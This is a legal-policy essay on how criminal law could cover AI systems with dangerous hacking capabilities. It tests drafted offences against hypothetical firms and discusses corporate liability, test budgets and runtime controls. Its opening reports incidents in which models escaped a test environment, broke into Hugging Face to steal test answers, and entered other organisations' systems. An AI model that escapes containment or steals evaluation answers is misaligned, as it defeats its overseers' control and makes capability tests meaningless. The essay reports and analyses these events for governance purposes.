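When a company runs its own model internally, no third party's choice comes between training and use. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual safeguards to measure their maximum capability. The models used a substantial amount of inference compute to get out of the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

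*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police about the attack before it knew whose models were responsible. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. Two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had left some test environments connected to the internet.

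Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, consider whether incidents like these could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute. They see a plausible case for recklessness where a company disables safeguards on a highly capable model and leaves it some connection to outside networks. They also note that a June 2026 executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases involving AI.

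However, the provision they rely on covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage, so the access itself must be intentional. Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread across the internet with no further direction from him. But Robert Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that its staff wanted their models to enter Hugging Face's. Above the Law doubts that the test was even reckless, since the company tried to contain the models and removing safeguards is standard practice when measuring hacking ability.

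A capability-defined offence would avoid the problem of intentional access, because the crime would be running the system, whether or not it escaped. OpenAI's staff meant to run the prototype, but they may not have known beforehand that it had a prohibited capability, since finding out was the purpose of the test. An offence with no exception for contained testing would therefore put a firm at legal risk for checking whether its system has the capabilities the legislature is worried about. Once a test has revealed such a capability, the firm has much less excuse for running the system again. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it. That would be a sensible response if the crime were running the system, but under a ban on possession, the encrypted file might still be illegal.

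The threat of prosecution may also discourage firms from reporting accidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident shows the need for better rules on sharing information. ControlAI's draft would require the Home Secretary to create a self-reporting scheme within six months, so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from reporting unintended results. The scheme would protect them only if they had taken specified precautions.

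### Finding the company guilty

An AI agent has no legal personality and cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors must attribute guilt to a company through its people. In the United States, an engineer running an authorised test easily meets the conditions for treating an employee's crime as the company's, but the engineer may have committed no crime. Cohen and colleagues point out that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carried out the intrusion.

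Knowledge may also be scattered among C's employees. An engineer might know that the scaffold had greatly improved the success rate, a manager might approve the larger token budget, and a security officer might see an unexplained alert. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Other American courts have been wary of using that approach to prove intent.

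Britain has moved towards the American position in two steps. Under the old "directing mind" rule, an organisation was usually guilty only if a board member had committed the offence. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 (reproduced in Better Regulation's *Attributing criminal liability for economic crimes to certain bodies*, 2023) made an organisation guilty if a senior manager committed a listed offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The list covered economic crimes such as fraud and bribery, so a new AI offence would not have counted unless Parliament added that offence to the list. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 then extended the test to every offence.

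Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) suggests that senior managers could include senior project managers and heads of divisions. At C, the test might therefore cover the person running the agent project, who would be far more likely than a director to know what the agents could do. But as of May 2026, prosecutors had brought no case under the 2023 version, so nobody knows how far down a company's hierarchy a court would apply the test.

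British law is stricter than American law in that a company can be liable even if its manager did not mean to benefit it. Suppose C's head of engineering uses the firm's agents at night to steal from its customers. An American court might acquit C after finding that the head acted only for personal gain, but a British court could convict C if running the agents was within the head's apparent authority. According to Mondaq, British prosecutors also need not show that the organisation authorised the conduct or knew of it.

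Prosecutors also have less room to compromise. Slaughter and May notes that deferred prosecution agreements, in which a company accepts penalties and reforms to avoid a conviction, remain largely limited to economic crimes. Unless Parliament extended them to the AI offence, prosecutors would have to either charge a firm that had reported its own accident or drop the case.

Section 250 does not help if no manager had the required state of mind. The Law Commission (2025), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has named criminal liability for the acts of AI as a possible future project. One of its examples, described by PPC Land, is a company whose AI system sends false statements to investors when "no humans checked the outputs". No employee knows the statements are false, and recklessness may be hard to prove if the particular risk seemed very unlikely. The Commission calls cases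 in which nobody is liable "liability gaps" (quoted in Legal Cheek).

### Responsibility, control and inspection

One way to close those gaps is to make the deployer liable for everything its agents do. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online post written after the OpenAI incident, proposes treating an AI system's acts as the deployer's own, even in criminal law. If the crime requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it. The post argues that liability prevents the most harm when it falls entirely on the party best able to prevent that harm, because that party then has to reduce the danger instead of producing paperwork to avoid blame.

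One commenter on the post objected that a dog's owner should pay the victim's medical bills, but the law should not treat the owner as having bitten someone. Another pointed out that companies would pay fines while individuals could go to prison, so anyone running a model would first set up a shell company. A third defended no-fault liability, arguing that a negligence rule can punish a firm for looking for risks, since its own test results become evidence against it.

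The proposal suits ordinary crimes that an AI agent carries out, but it helps little with an offence defined by a system's capabilities. If the crime is operating a system with a banned ability, the operator commits it by running the system, whatever the agents do, so the important question is what the operator knew.

There is a strong case for making the operator, Firm C, primarily responsible on that basis. C chooses the tools and the budget, has the logs, and can stop the agents at any time. It is also the only one of the three firms involved once the system is complete. Firm A can't withdraw weights it has published, and Firm B can't see C's scaffold.

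But C may control the model without knowing what it can do. C can't read B's weights to find out what B trained the model to do, and researchers have deliberately hidden abilities inside models that ordinary use did not reveal. B's description of the model may be missing or wrong. The capability may first appear many hours into a run, while C's staff are asleep. Automatically blaming whoever was running the system risks repeating the Tempe case, in which only the backup driver faced charges.

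Even if C doesn't understand what its agents can do, it can still keep them off outside networks until it has tested them, and raise their token budget in steps. Trial runs of 1 million and 10 million tokens would together add only 11% to the computing for one run of 100 million. They wouldn't always give a clear warning, since no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. But a firm that counted completed steps could see progress well before a model first finished the whole task.

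A court can fairly judge C by whether it took these precautions. If C skipped them despite warnings, it consciously took the risk. If C took them and relied on honest test results from B, a jury would have little reason to convict C for the first run that went further than anyone expected. C would have a much weaker defence if it then read the logs and restarted the agents.

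## Ways of writing the offence, tested on the same facts

The wording of the offence largely determines whether Firm C is guilty, and whether Firm A or Firm B is guilty with it. The five drafts below are invented. In each, "the prohibited capability" means the ability to take over a well-defended computer network, in at least half of attempts, with no person directing the steps.

1. Total compute: "A person commits an offence by training a model without a permit if the compute used to train it and every model it descends from exceeds 10^24 FLOP."
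2. End of training: "A person commits an offence by knowingly or recklessly training a model that has the prohibited capability when its training ends."
3. Bounded modification: "A person commits an offence by training or modifying a model that a competent tester could give the prohibited capability within the scheduled budget, if the person knows this or consciously ignores a substantial risk of it."
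4. Separate crimes: "It is an offence (a) to train a model knowing that it has the prohibited capability; (b) to change a model, or the software around it, in order to give it that capability, alone or with other software; or (c) to operate a system knowing that it has that capability, or consciously ignoring a substantial risk that it does."
5. Breach of duty: "A person who carries on a listed activity must first test the model or system, secure it and obtain a licence, as regulations require. Failing to do so without reasonable excuse is an offence."

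Suppose the activities listed in the breach-of-duty draft are training with more than 10^23 FLOP, fine-tuning on computer-security tasks, and letting agents work unattended on one task for more than 10 million tokens.

Suppose also that A's managers received a memo warning that a little fine-tuning might make the model dangerous, and they published the weights without checking. B deliberately trained its version to take over networks so that it could sell it to security testers, and expected customers to supply the scaffold. C built its scaffold for ordinary office IT work, but saw the system take over a copy of a well-defended network in a trial and kept running the system. Scaffolds as good as C's were already public when A finished training, and none of the firms had a permit or licence.

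### Who is guilty under each draft

| Draft | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Not guilty: 90% of the line | Not guilty: 90.4% of the line | Not guilty: trained nothing |
| End of training | Not guilty: model scores 2 | Not guilty: model scores 20 | Not guilty: trained nothing |
| Bounded modification | Guilty of reckless training | Guilty of knowing modification | Not guilty: changed no weights |
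| Separate crimes | Not guilty | Guilty of enhancing | Guilty of operating |
| Breach of duty | Guilty of training without the required tests and licence | Guilty of fine-tuning without a licence | Guilty of operating without a licence |

Under the total-compute draft, nobody would be guilty here, but a harmless person could be later. If other people kept modifying B's version in turn, each using as much compute as B, the 28th modifier (counting B) would push the total over the threshold, even if that person was only teaching the model to write poetry.

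It can also be disputed which computation counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether regulators should count computation twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. If A repeated 15% of its run, counting the repeated work would bring its total to 1.035×10^24 FLOP and make it guilty. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting repeated work, because developers could otherwise hide much of their development. But it also recommends leaving out open resources, which might remove A's published model from B's total.

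The end-of-training draft targets the danger more directly, but it doesn't cover anything that happens after training. It also depends on measuring capabilities, which may be hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's capabilities are hardest to establish during training and may sometimes be indeterminate until training ends or later. They add that if dangerous properties trigger legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for them. That incentive is stronger when developers could go to prison for what they find.

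Under the bounded-modification draft, A is guilty because a tester could repeat B's cheap fine-tuning, add a public scaffold and reach a score of 70. Yet C, the only firm running a prohibited system, commits no offence. The draft also covers too many people who modify models. Once the government announces that A's model could be turned into a prohibited system within the budget, anyone who fine-tunes it, even for poetry, knowingly modifies such a model. The legislature could avoid this by covering only modifications that substantially reduce the work still needed to produce a prohibited system. B's fine-tuning would still be covered, because afterwards a tester needs to add only a scaffold.

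Separate crimes allow each mental state to match what the person can know. The enhancing offence requires a purpose because most modifiers have harmless aims, while recklessness is enough for an operator, who can watch the system and stop it. Under ControlAI's draft, by contrast, recklessness is enough for developing a system but not for operating one. B's plan to sell to security testers is no defence under the wording above, so a legislature would probably want to exempt authorised security work. A commits none of these offences, despite ignoring the memo.

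Only the breach-of-duty draft covers all three firms, and the prosecution need not prove who created the capability. However, a firm whose model was harmless would be equally guilty under it, so the maximum sentence should be much lower. The licence has a precedent in the American superintelligence bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from that department. A's training run used only 9% of the 10^25 operations that would trigger the pause.

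A duty to test also achieves little if a firm that finds a danger may publish the model anyway. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, says that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. It also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. The regulations would therefore need to specify which test results prevent a release.

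### Changing one fact at a time

The next table changes one fact in each column and leaves the others as they were.

| Draft | A keeps its weights private | B is careless, not knowing | C never tests its system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Nobody guilty | Nobody guilty | Nobody guilty |
| End of training | Nobody guilty | Nobody guilty | Nobody guilty |
| Bounded modification | A guilty | A guilty; B escapes | A and B guilty |
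| Separate crimes | Nobody guilty | C guilty; B escapes | B guilty; C escapes unless it ignored a known risk |
| Breach of duty | A guilty | All guilty | All guilty |

If A keeps its weights private, B and C have no model to work on, so no prohibited system appears. A is still guilty under the bounded-modification draft, although no outsider can carry out the modification. Limiting that draft to models that the trainer publishes would fix this, but it would then not cover a firm whose poor security lets a thief copy the weights. The duty to secure the model does cover that firm. If A's own staff did what B and C did, A would be guilty of both enhancing and operating under the separate-crimes draft, but nobody would be guilty under the total-compute and end-of-training drafts, as before.

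In the second variation, B trains its model to repair security flaws and never considers that the model might learn to exploit them. B does not act with the purpose of creating the prohibited capability or consciously ignore a risk, so it is not guilty of either serious offence. It is still guilty under the breach-of-duty draft, because it fine-tuned the model on security tasks without a licence. A fine suits this conduct better than the sentence for someone who set out to build an intrusion system.

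If C never tests, it benefits from its ignorance under the operating offence, which is the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. The doctrine of willful blindness helps only if prosecutors can show that C suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. A separate duty to test removes most of the advantage of not testing, but only if the penalty is high enough. If the penalty for not testing is a small fine, and a test might reveal something that carries a long prison sentence, a firm will prefer the fine. The law could protect a firm that tests, stops the system promptly and reports the result.

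### A budget for the bounded test

The phrase "within the scheduled budget" needs numerical limits. Those below are illustrative, and the costs use the chip speed and prices given earlier, with engineers at $150 an hour.

| Resource | Limit | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10^22 FLOP | $14,000 |
| Engineering | Two specialists for four weeks | $48,000 |
| Scaffolding | Software and methods public when training ended | Included in engineering |
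| Inference | 100 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each | $4,600 |

The tester prepares the system and then makes 100 attempts on an official test network. The model is within reach if at least 60 succeed. A system with a true success rate of 50% would reach 60 in only about 3% of such tests, so the developer is unlikely to fail by chance when the system is borderline.

A budget answers part of the vagueness objection because it supplies the measure of ease missing from the words "can easily be modified" in Sanders and Casar's early summary. Stan's account of the bill's definition as introduced does not mention those words. The court would consider the result of a described procedure on a real model instead of predicting what an ability "could lead to". The developer can also run the procedure before release to find out whether its model passes. For this to be fair, a negative result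 from an approved tester should be a complete defence, provided the developer gave the tester the right model and hid nothing.

The court also no longer has to decide whether training revealed an ability or created one. A budget gives A a reason to make the model harder for an attacker to modify. Filtering hacking material out of the pretraining data might raise the fine-tuning needed from 3.6×10^21 FLOP to more than 10^22, which would take the model outside the offence.

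"Competent tester" is still a matter of judgement, since two specialists with good training tasks may succeed where another pair fails. A model that needs slightly more than the budget is legal but almost as dangerous, and an attacker with a million dollars can far exceed these limits. A larger budget would account for more of those attackers, but it would also cover more models that are already public. Reason's complaint about outlawing today's AI would then apply to this draft too, unless the draft covered only new releases.

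The whole test costs about $67,000, which is roughly 5% of the cost of A's pretraining and about 13 times the cost of B's fine-tuning. Requiring it is therefore reasonable for a firm that trains large models from scratch, but very burdensome for an ordinary modifier.

### Why the budget goes out of date

A fixed compute budget achieves more each year as methods improve. If fine-tuning became three times as efficient each year, the rate estimated earlier for training, then in three years 10^22 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7×10^23 today. A model that needed well over 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning to become dangerous when A published it could then need less than that, even though its weights had not changed.

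The limit to methods "public when training ended" keeps A from becoming guilty because of that later change. It does not protect the public from the old model, so the law still needs an offence of operating a dangerous system. Using current methods for every test would keep the standard realistic, but two firms could then publish equally capable models a year apart and only the second would be guilty.

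Falling chip prices cause the opposite problem, because an attacker with the same money can soon afford more than 10^22 FLOP. A regulator would therefore have to revise both the methods and the amounts. The research group LawAI accepts that some threshold is necessary even though any threshold eventually becomes obsolete. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The Center wants Congress to require a dynamic definition based on capability.

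A dynamic definition is easier to defend for a reporting duty than for a crime. If an offence that uses one carries a prison sentence, each revision should apply only to training that starts after a notice period, and the government should publish the full test before that period begins.

### What authorities can control while a model runs

An operating offence is easier to enforce if someone can see what a system is doing and stop it. Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, rates 20 ways of doing this: six for monitoring a system, seven for verifying reports about it and seven for enforcing limits. Fifteen use technology that at least one major provider already has in production, including token counts for each request, usage limits, isolated environments for tools and account suspensions. Two more could be ready in about two or three years, and two need long-term research. The last,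 measuring the energy each request uses, is speculative.

Rate limits show what such controls could do if C rented access to a hosted model. According to the provider documents in Ansari's survey, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute. If all of C's 100 billion tokens counted towards that limit, the work would take more than six years. A customer allowed 10 million tokens a minute could finish the same work in a week. The limit slows a small, unknown customer far more than a large one, so providers need to check what a customer plans to do before raising its limit.

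The controls work best against people with few resources. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 adequate against a low-capability user, but only three against a highly capable one. None is adequate against a state that deploys the model itself, because it can run the model on its own hardware and ignore the provider's rules. C is not a state, but it can do the same because it has downloaded B's weights.

Fine-tuning weakens these controls too. B can train away refusals and other safeguards that depend on the weights. A separate output filter, a usage limit or an account suspension can survive if someone other than B controls the server. Ansari therefore gives more weight to verification, which can show which model is running. Signed records of an agent's actions could also help a court reconstruct C's system after C had changed its settings. Current versions of these records mostly let the provider check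 its own records. A stronger form that an outsider could verify is not yet in use.

There are good objections to relying on this approach. Monitoring every request intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a few training runs. Detection based on the amount of computing becomes less reliable as models become more efficient, and a user can split work among several providers. The ratings are also partly subjective. Ansari assigned them alone, and a second person checked seven of the 20, agreeing on five and rating the other two slightly more cautiously. The ratings cover hosted commercial services, so the high readiness figure does not apply to open weights on a private computer.

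### Regulating large developers as entities

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these definitions by regulating large developers as companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. These companies would have to report major new capabilities regularly and disclose any decision likely to add substantial capability, whether through a new model, further training or a new scaffold.

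Under this approach, nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. If A, B and C were departments of one large company, the company would have the same duties whichever department added the capability. The regulator could also examine risks that a test of one model would miss, such as a stolen algorithm, or a strong general agent combined with a weaker model that has dangerous specialist knowledge. Banks are a precedent, because their products change quickly and a failure in their internal processes can make a safe product risky.

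One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one for some purposes. They add that such a scheme would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier.

Their other objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to firms well behind the frontier, is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good way to regulate those firms. A's pretraining cost about $1.25 million, so unless A spends heavily on other research, none of the three firms is likely to be covered. The objection has also become stronger since 2025, as companies have published the weights of much more capable models. Strict limits on using and possessing such models might become necessary, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that those limits would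 threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They also favour large investments in protecting critical infrastructure.

A proposal in Lawfare would place all frontier developers under a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. The Cato Institute points to FINRA, which regulates American securities brokers, as a framework that draws on industry expertise and keeps pace with the industry. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle development. The Lawfare proposal would guard against both with a government supervisor and appeals to the federal courts. Even so, an industry body is a poor choice for defining a serious crime, because its members could write rules that send their smaller competitors to prison.

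Spending is more useful as a trigger for duties than as an element of a serious offence. A firm can predict its spending and a prosecutor can prove it from the accounts, but spending a billion dollars on research is not wrong in itself. The breach-of-duty draft could use this trigger for the largest developers and keep its activity-based triggers for firms like B and C.

### Trade-offs between the drafts

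| Draft | Fair warning | Coverage of A, B and C | Ease of proof | Burden on open research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | High | None | High, except near the line | Low below the line; a permit above it |
| End of training | Moderate | None | Moderate | Low |
| Bounded modification | High with an official test, otherwise low | A and B | Moderate, but expensive | High |
| Separate crimes | High for deliberate conduct | B and C | Low, because intent and knowledge are hard to prove | Low outside security research |
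| Breach of duty | High if the rules are detailed | All three | High | Depends on which activities the rules list |

Making a conviction easier usually means proving less about the defendant. The separate-crimes draft requires evidence of what B wanted and what C knew, which may exist only in private messages. The breach-of-duty draft requires little more than proof that a certificate is missing, but its absence doesn't show whether anyone intended or foresaw a danger. A legislature can therefore justify a long sentence under the first draft but only a modest one under the second.

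The drafts also work better together. The enhancing and operating offences could cover B's deliberate training and C's decision to keep running its system. A breach-of-duty offence could cover A's decision to ignore the memo, and A could be required to pass the bounded test before publishing. Not running the test would be a modest offence. Publishing after the model failed it could carry a heavier sentence, because A would have known that a small amount of further work would make the model dangerous.

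Open research would still bear much of the cost, since a $67,000 test may exceed a small project's budget. Williams and colleagues suggest limiting any duties on modifiers to those likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. Government testing could help modifiers who still had duties. A bill summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn describes a programme in the US Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems, and a similar programme could test open models free of charge. It would need to work quickly, because a university that waited a year for a result would in practice be banned from publishing until then.
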